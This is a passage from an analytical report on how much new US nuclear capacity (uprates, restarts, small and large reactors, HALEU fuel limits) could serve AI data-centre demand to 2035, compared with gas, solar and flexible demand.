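| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | Utah | 18 June | Possible small data centre with NVIDIA |
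| Deployable Energy | Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Pilot project with an unnamed customer |
| Aalo Atomics | Aalo-X | Idaho | 4 July | 10 MW for a data centre in 2027 |

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the core or are absorbed without effect, and some split other atoms. Engineers describe the balance with the *multiplication factor*:

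k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. At exactly 1 the reactor is critical, and the reaction continues at a steady rate. A reactor can be critical at almost any power, whether it produces a thousandth of a watt or 3,000 MW of heat. In a *zero-power* test the reactor makes so little heat that it needs no real cooling system, and its fuel stays only slightly radioactive.

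Such a test proves that the company has enough fuel in the right arrangement, that its calculations of neutron behaviour are about right, and that the controls can start and stop the reaction. It also shows that the company can obtain fuel and prepare acceptable safety documents. Aalo did this about eight months after breaking ground, which is very fast for any nuclear project. But physicists first achieved criticality in 1942, and it is the easiest part of a reactor's behaviour to calculate in advance.

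Several harder steps remain before steady commercial power:

1. The reactor has to run at full power. The coolant must then remove the heat reliably, including the heat that the fuel keeps giving off after a shutdown, and the core's behaviour changes as it warms up.
2. The company has to add a turbine or another system that turns the heat into electricity.
3. The whole plant has to run for months or years. Radiation and high temperatures slowly damage materials, and leaks or worn parts may appear only after a long time.
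4. The company needs permission to sell power commercially. The Department of Energy authorised these tests, but an ordinary commercial plant needs an NRC licence.
5. A factory has to make the reactors repeatedly at a price that customers will pay.

Even a finished plant of a proven type needs time after criticality. Vogtle 3 took almost five months to reach commercial operation.

Valar is the only one of the four reported to have produced electricity since its test. It raised the Ward 250 to about 10 kW of heat and used power from the reactor to run NVIDIA computing hardware. At the efficiency of an ordinary nuclear plant, 10 kW of heat would give a little over 3 kW of electricity, about what one of NVIDIA's newest GPUs needs when its share of the rack's other equipment is included. The demonstration showed that the parts can be connected, but it provided little evidence about whether they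 could supply a data centre.

Aalo has the most specific plan, but it had not named a data centre operator or a buyer for its 10 MW when Data Center Frontier reviewed the tests in July. Deployable Energy and its partner GridMarket want to install 500 MW a year from 2030 to 2035, or 3 GW in total. At 10 MW per reactor, that would mean about one a week. This is a sales target rather than a forecast of supply, because no company has yet made microreactors in series.

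### Fuel as a separate limit

Many of the new designs need *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), a fuel that hardly anyone makes. HALEU contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235, the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, and today's large reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%. Small cores lose more neutrons through their surface, and the fast neutrons in sodium-cooled reactors are less likely to split an atom, so these designs need a higher share of uranium-235 to keep the reaction going.

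Natrium, the Xe-100, Hermes 2, Aurora and many microreactors use HALEU, but the BWRX-300 and the SMR-300 do not. The projects in the table that need HALEU would supply about 2.2 GW in total, and the others about 1.3 GW.

HALEU takes more uranium and more work to produce. If the enrichment plant leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in its waste, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of fuel is:

natural uranium = (enrichment − 0.25%) ÷ (0.71% − 0.25%)

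Making a kilogram of fuel enriched to 4.5% takes about 9 kg of natural uranium. The Xe-100's fuel is enriched to as much as 15.5%, which takes 33 kg and about four and a half times as much enrichment work. Each kilogram also produces more energy, which makes up for much of the difference. Roughly four fifths of the work goes into reaching the ordinary 4.5%, so the technology for the last step is not the obstacle. Enrichment companies need new licences, equipment and transport containers for the more concentrated material, and they hesitate to pay for these before customers have reactors. Developers struggle to finance reactors without a fuel supply.

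In 2022, Russia was the only commercial source of HALEU fuel. TerraPower had planned to buy Kemmerer's first fuel there but dropped the plan after Russia invaded Ukraine. That December it announced a delay of at least two years from its 2028 target because no other supplier could be ready, according to World Nuclear News' *HALEU fuel availability delays Natrium reactor project*. Kemmerer is the clearest case of a fuel shortage delaying a project. Edwin Lyman replied in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Expert Statement on Delay of Natrium Nuclear Reactor* (2022) that the timetable had been far too optimistic for other reasons too, including further gaps in the supply chain. His view looks right in hindsight, because TerraPower did not receive its construction permit until 2026 and would have missed the 2028 target even if it had the fuel.

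Centrus, the main US producer of HALEU, makes it at Piketon, Ohio, under a federal contract. It had produced about 900 kg by mid-2025, at a plant designed to make 900 kg a year. The Department of Energy has estimated that developers could need more than 40 tonnes by 2030, which would take that plant over 40 years to make. One Xe-100 core holds more than 200,000 pebbles with about 7 grams of uranium each, or roughly 1.4 tonnes in total. Filling the four reactors at Long Mott with HALEU would use more than six years of the plant's output, though a first core may need less enrichment.

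To help close the gap, the government awarded $900 million each to Centrus and a newer company, General Matter, in January 2026 to build larger HALEU plants. It is also sharing out its own limited stocks, and made conditional commitments to five developers in April 2025, according to Industrial Info Resources. In June 2026 it began negotiating with Oklo and four other companies over nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium, which some reactors could use instead of HALEU. The companies would have to pay for the processing plants and their security, so this is unlikely to be a quick solution.

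Enriched uranium also has to be made into fuel. X-energy finished the main structure of its first fuel factory, in Oak Ridge, in September 2026. The factory should be able to supply 11 Xe-100 reactors, which is enough for Long Mott and the first stage of Cascade but less than a fifth of Amazon's 5 GW. The factory does not enrich uranium, and X-energy told investors that its supply of enriched uranium depends on licence changes at enrichment plants it does not own.

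Reactors that use ordinary fuel avoid this shortage but still rely on foreign suppliers, which provided about 77% of the enrichment that US reactor operators bought in 2025. Darlington's delay shows that a project can fall years behind without any fuel problem, and Kemmerer may face both fuel and other delays. TerraPower originally needed its first load of fuel in 2025 for a reactor due in 2028, according to Nuclear Engineering International. With the same three-year allowance, a reactor due in 2031 needs its fuel in 2028.

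## What nuclear power can add by 2028, 2030 and 2035, set against AI demand

Restarts and uprates could add almost 2 GW to US nuclear capacity by the end of 2028. Over the same two years, US data centres will probably add about 10 GW of average demand. Nuclear power could cover a larger share of the growth by 2035, but only if owners finish several reactors that nobody has yet agreed to pay for.

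### How much more power data centres will need

In its November outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used 485 TWh in 2025. In the same outlook, the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

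The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, from April, had a slightly lower central figure of 950 TWh. The agency starts from the number of servers the computer industry expects to ship. It assumes yearly shipments of AI accelerators will be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025, and AI data centres account for about two thirds of the growth in electricity use. In its faster case, companies adopt AI sooner and suppliers overcome their shortages. In its slower cases, AI earns less than investors hoped or models need less energy. The agency thinks shortages make the faster case less likely before 2030, but it sees a real chance of higher growth afterwards.

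In its 2025 report, the IEA expected the United States to account for about 45% of global growth in data-centre electricity demand to 2030. At the same share, the growth in the April forecast would include about 210 TWh in the United States between 2025 and 2030.

Other US forecasts differ mainly in what they count:

- In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, forecast that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The range depends largely on how many GPUs companies buy and how heavily they use them.
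- In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that US AI capacity alone could grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030.
- Rhodium Group cites about 80 GW of peak demand from the data centre growth planned for 2030. This reflects developers' plans, and some of those data centres will never open.

The table converts these forecasts to the same measure, assuming that a data centre uses 70% of its capacity on average.

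| Forecast of US growth | Period | Published growth | Average demand added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley, low | 2023–2028 | 149 TWh | 3.4 GW |
| IEA, estimated US share | 2025–2030 | 210 TWh | 4.8 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, AI only | 2025–2030 | over 45 GW of capacity | over 6 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley, high | 2023–2028 | 404 TWh | 9.2 GW |
| Developers' plans | 2025–2030 | 80 GW of capacity | 11 GW |

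Grid operators receive requests for even more power, because a developer can apply for a connection long before it has a customer or a loan. In Texas, large customers had requested more than 230 GW by January 2026, up from 63 GW in December 2024, according to the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA warns that developers may build only a limited part of what they have requested.

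Forecast growth in total electricity use also makes the highest figures doubtful. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecast that total US use would rise by close to 2% in 2026. That is roughly 90 TWh, or an average of 10 GW, and it includes air conditioning and industry as well as data centres. On that forecast, data centres could add 11 GW that year only if other customers cut their use. The calculations below therefore use 5 GW a year as the main estimate and 11 GW a year as the upper limit, with each rate held constant to 2035.

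### New nuclear supply in three cases

The supply estimates count only output that did not exist at the start of December 2026. They leave out the 9.2 GW of existing output that large buyers have contracted for, and rest on these assumptions:

- **Uprates.** In the low case, only Google's uprates arrive by 2030, and owners finish just the contracted 1.7 GW by 2035. The middle case has two thirds of the contracted capacity by 2030 and all the projects on the NRC's list by 2035. The high case follows the earliest dates that the NRC's list allows, then reaches the 3 GW that Rhodium Group thinks possible by the mid-2030s.
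- **Restarts.** Palisades is running by 2028 in every case. Crane slips past 2028 in the low case, and Duane Arnold past 2030. All three reactors obtain the licence renewals they need to run in 2035.
- **Small reactors.** By 2035 the low case has only Kemmerer and Hermes 2, and the middle case adds Long Mott and Clinch River. In the high case, all seven leading US projects are complete, along with the rest of Google's order from Kairos and the first two TerraPower reactors for Meta.
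- **Large reactors.** The middle case has one of the two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer by 2035. The high case has both, plus two at a site that already holds a licence.
- **Closures.** A 2022 California law kept the 2.2 GW Diablo Canyon plant open until 2029 for one reactor and 2030 for the other. Both close then in the low case and stay open in the high case. The middle case subtracts half the plant's capacity, treating closure as about as likely as not. The low case also loses 2 GW of single-reactor plants after the federal tax credit ends in 2032.

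Each cell gives the low, middle and high cases in GW.

| Route | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprates | 0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 1.1 / 1.8 | 1.7 / 2.4 / 3.0 |
| Restarts | 0.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.3 / 2.3 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 2.3 |
| Small reactors | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 1.0 / 4.4 |
| Large reactors | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.1 / 4.4 |
| Closures | 0 / 0 / 0 | −2.2 / −1.1 / 0 | −4.2 / −1.1 / 0 |
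| **Net addition** | **0.8 / 1.8 / 1.9** | **0.1 / 2.4 / 4.5** | **0.2 / 5.7 / 14.1** |

In the middle case, the fleet's capacity would grow by about 2.5% by 2030. That fits the IEA's forecast in *Electricity 2026*, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, that US nuclear output will stay "relatively stable" until then.

Closures matter despite their small row in the table, because losing one large plant would cancel nearly everything the restarts add. In Rhodium Group's modelling, nuclear power produces a smaller share of US electricity in 2040 than in 2024, partly because of cheap gas and the end of the tax credit. Long contracts with technology companies reduce the risk of closure at the plants they cover.

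The next table compares the net additions with demand growth from the end of 2026, using a 91% capacity factor. The last row assumes that each GW powers 200,000 of NVIDIA's newest GPUs and that the grid supplies them during refuelling.

| Measure | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output added (GW) | 0.7 / 1.6 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 2.2 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 5.2 / 12.8 |
| Share of growth at 5 GW a year | 7% / 16% / 17% | under 1% / 11% / 20% | under 1% / 12% / 29% |
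| Share of growth at 11 GW a year | 3% / 7% / 8% | under 1% / 5% / 9% | under 1% / 5% / 13% |
| GPUs supported (thousands) | 160 / 360 / 380 | 20 / 480 / 900 | 40 / 1,100 / 2,800 |

In the middle case, new nuclear output covers about an eighth of data centre growth by 2035 at the slower rate of growth. Some of that output would go to other customers, since two rural cooperatives are buying Palisades' output and Long Mott would serve a chemical plant. The GPU figures understate the computing power available in 2035. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, a gigawatt from either a nuclear or a gas plant will do about 20 times as much computing then as in 2026.

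The IEA expects nuclear generation for data centres worldwide to rise from around 75 TWh a year to nearly 120 TWh in 2030. That increase of about 45 TWh requires no new reactors, because the 9.2 GW of existing US output under contract could produce about 73 TWh a year.

### What a year's delay costs

Paying $50 more per MWh for a constant 1 GW costs $438 million a year, far less than the rest of the campus costs. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion for a 1 GW campus. It spreads the cost of the computing hardware over five years and that of everything else over 15, at 8% interest.

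| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware ($20 billion) | $5.0 billion |
| Buildings and other equipment ($10 billion) | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity at $100 per MWh | $0.9 billion |
| Extra cost of electricity at $150 per MWh | $0.4 billion |

The extra $50 equals about 7% of the yearly cost of the chips and buildings. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40 billion to $50 billion per GW. At that cost, the share would fall to 4 or 5%.

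To cover its costs with electricity at $100 per MWh, the campus has to bring in about $7.1 billion a year. A one-year delay postpones all of that revenue, but the owner's loss depends on when it learns of the delay. If it has already installed the chips, it still has to pay the campus's yearly cost of $6.2 billion. That is more than the extra $50 per MWh would cost over a 20-year contract, which is $4.3 billion in today's money at the same 8% interest. If the owner has finished the buildings but can postpone buying the chips, it loses about $1.2 billion plus the profit it would have made. The $1.2 billion alone would cover the extra $50 per MWh for almost three years.

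Many AI companies could afford expensive nuclear power, but sellers usually can't deliver it soon enough. The next AP1000 might sell its output for $161 per MWh, roughly $86 more than Amazon appears to be paying at Susquehanna. For 1 GW, the difference would be about $750 million a year, or 12% of the yearly cost of the chips and buildings. The bigger problem is waiting until 2035 or 2039 for the power. Camacho (2026), in *Pressure grows for nuclear power to get steel in the ground*, reported in March that companies were signing electricity contracts for data centres due to open in 2028.

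Price becomes more important later in the contract. A 20-year contract spans about four generations of chips, and a buyer committed to $161 per MWh in 2045 will be competing with companies that may have found cheaper electricity. The high price is easiest to justify in the first years of a campus, when a new reactor is least likely to be supplying power.

### Gas turbines, solar power and flexible demand

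Developers who can't wait for the grid have usually turned to gas. The largest data centre to rely mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and used fewer once a grid connection was ready, according to the IEA. The agency thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even 15 GW is more than three times what nuclear power adds by then in the high case.

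But buyers can now wait five years or more for a large gas turbine. Manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, and US customers alone ordered roughly 54 GW in 2025. About a tenth of those orders were directly for data centres. A turbine ordered in December 2026 might therefore arrive at the end of 2031. That is after Crane and Duane Arnold are due to restart, but three and a half years before the earliest date for a newly ordered AP1000. Developers that ordered in 2024 or 2025 are better placed, and others use smaller engines or fuel cells. In February 2026, construction had not begun on three quarters of the 50 GW of on-site projects that the IEA tracked by satellite.

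An isolated gas plant also needs many spare turbines. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. A gas turbine is available 85 to 95% of the time. If ten 100 MW turbines supply a 1 GW campus and each is available 95% of the time, all ten are available only 60% of the time (0.95^10). The IEA estimates that such a campus needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more. Spare turbines don't help if the only gas pipeline fails.

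The agency estimates the cost of this power at $180 to $220 per MWh when turbines are available 85% of the time. Its own inputs seem to imply only about $92 per MWh for a campus running at 70% of capacity, with 1.7 GW of turbines at $2,000 per kW, repaid over 20 years at 7%, and gas at $4 per million British thermal units (MBtu). The real cost probably depends heavily on how much backup the customer insists on. At $92, gas power is much cheaper than power from the next AP1000, but at $200 it is more expensive.

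**Solar power with batteries** avoids the turbine queue. To supply a constant 1 GW, a developer might build 5 GW of panels, since solar farms produce about a quarter of their capacity on average and the batteries lose some energy. Sixteen hours of storage would power the campus overnight. At assumed prices of $1,200 per kW for the panels and $250 per kWh for the batteries, the system costs $10 billion, about the same as 1 GW of AP1000 capacity before interest. If yearly charges are 8% of the price of the panels and 11% of the price of the batteries, which wear out sooner, the electricity costs about $105 per MWh. A backup gas plant for cloudy weeks would add perhaps $15 per MWh, plus fuel.

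Developers can build a solar farm in a year or two once they have the land and permits, but 5 GW of panels covers more than 100 square kilometres, which makes solar power hard to use at a campus near a city. Most data centres buy solar power through the grid anyway, and the IEA expects renewable sources to supply over 200 TWh more to data centres in 2030 than they do now, more than four times the increase from nuclear power. Federal tax credits for wind and solar power will end over the next few years, sooner than those for nuclear power.

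**Flexible demand** could be faster still. Power systems are built to meet the few hours of highest demand each year, so some capacity is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimated that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their yearly use by an average of 0.25%. For a campus that costs $7.1 billion a year to own and run, losing 0.25% of its computing would waste about $18 million a year. That is far less than the $438 million added by the higher electricity price, or the cost of any new power plant.

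Those 76 GW are an upper estimate, because the study compared total demand with total supply and did not check whether each local line could carry the extra power. A training run may also lose more than 0.25% of its work if thousands of chips have to stop and restart together. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better use of existing lines could let grids worldwide take up to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in queues, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IEA report describes nuclear growth and need for grid flexibility*. Because flexibility doesn't produce electricity, existing plants would have to run more, and in much of the United States those plants burn gas.

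| Source | Wait if the project starts now | Cost per MWh | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprate | 2 years or more | about $62, plus fuel | A few GW in total |
| Restart | about 3 years | $67–88 or more | No good candidates left |
| Next AP1000 | 8.5–12 years | about $161 | Construction risk |
| On-site gas | up to 5 years or more | $92–220 | Turbine queue |
| Solar, batteries and gas backup | 2–3 years | about $120, plus fuel | Land |
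| Flexible grid connection | depends on the local grid | grid price, plus lost computing | Local lines and rules |

### Gas first, nuclear later at Savannah River

The federal plan for a 1 GW data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would start with gas and add reactors later. It includes about 2 GW of on-site generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Based on the IEA's estimate of how many spare turbines a campus needs, the extra capacity could provide backup and leave 0.3 to 0.7 GW for the surrounding grid.

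In July the plan had no construction schedule or electricity price, according to Data Center Frontier, and the phased lease, permits and security reviews were unfinished.

A reactor added later would have to compete with the gas plant's fuel cost alone. At 40% efficiency, a gas plant uses about 8.5 MBtu of fuel per MWh, which costs $34 at the IEA's gas price of $4 per MBtu. Buying power from a new AP1000 at $161 per MWh instead would raise the campus's yearly electricity cost by about $1.1 billion. Gas would have to cost about $19 per MBtu for the reactor to break even. If later AP1000s cost $105 per MWh, as Spangler and colleagues project for the fourth plant, the break-even gas price would be about $12 per MBtu, roughly what European buyers paid in 2025.

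The owner might have other reasons to switch. Replacing the gas would prevent about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so the owner would have to value each tonne at about $280 to justify reactor power at $161 per MWh on climate grounds alone. The government could also make later phases of the owner's lease depend on building a reactor. Without such a condition, burning gas will probably remain the owner's cheapest choice.

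Water could also complicate the switch. Developers plan six very large AI campuses along the Savannah River, with energy needs rivalling New York City's (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*). The power plants supplying them will draw water from the same river. A reactor needs much more cooling water than a simple gas turbine, which releases most of its waste heat through its exhaust.

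ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy is also planning an AI data centre and gas complex at a former uranium enrichment site in Kentucky. Developers can already order the gas part of these plans.

### Whether power will limit AI, and whether nuclear power will help

The federal government wants to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. Rhodium Group calculates that this would require adding 15 GW a year from 2030, nearly three times the fastest yearly pace of the 1980s. Worldwide, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* counts 45 GW of conditional agreements between data centre operators and small reactor projects, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024.

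To cover half of US data centre growth at the slower rate of 5 GW a year, owners would have to open about 2.7 GW of nuclear capacity every year, or five AP1000s every two years. If construction takes seven years, reactors opening in 2035 need their first concrete in 2028, and only V.C. Summer and one proposal in Kentucky aim to start construction that early. Nuclear power therefore cannot realistically cover half of the growth before the late 2030s. Reactors would also have to become much cheaper. The Department of Energy estimates that they need to cost about $3,600 per kW to spread quickly, according to Rhodium Group. That is less than half of the $7,800 that Spangler and colleagues project for the third AP1000 plant.

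The companies' spending so far does not suggest that they are counting on this. Camacho, citing S&P Global, reports that they have invested more than $8 billion in advanced nuclear companies since 2018. The IEA puts the planned capital spending of leading data centre companies at $715 billion for 2026 alone.

Sceptics who expect nuclear power to matter little have the better case up to 2030, because a large reactor started now would not be finished by then. After 2030, their case depends on reactor projects continuing to slip and other sources continuing to grow. The first assumption is well supported, but the second is less certain because buyers face long waits for gas turbines, local opposition has stopped some data centres, and gas prices could rise as exports grow. Nuclear power can also matter greatly to one company even if its share of national supply is small. Crane's 835 MW, for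 example, could run about 170,000 of the newest GPUs for Microsoft.

A third view is that a shortage of power won't hold AI back for long. Epoch AI argues this in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), reasoning that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and that companies will pay for whichever source is available. The cost argument is convincing, but until factories can make more turbines and transformers, higher bids will mostly move one buyer ahead of another in the queue.

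In the short term, chip supply may limit AI growth more than power does. The IEA cites estimates that global production of high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other equipment, those servers would need 30 to 35 GW of power. If utilities and developers can connect that much each year, building more power stations would not add computing capacity until the memory shortage ends. Morales, however, calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck.

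Power and chips can each limit AI at different times and places. A finished data centre without a grid connection is short of power even while chips are scarce everywhere. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the memory shortage could ease in 2028. A new grid connection can take five to ten years, and turbines ordered now may not arrive until 2031. So power is most likely to hold back AI between about 2028 and 2031, unless flexible demand frees much of the grid's idle capacity. Nuclear power can add only 2 to 5 GW in those years, even if the reactor restarts go to plan and Diablo Canyon stays open.
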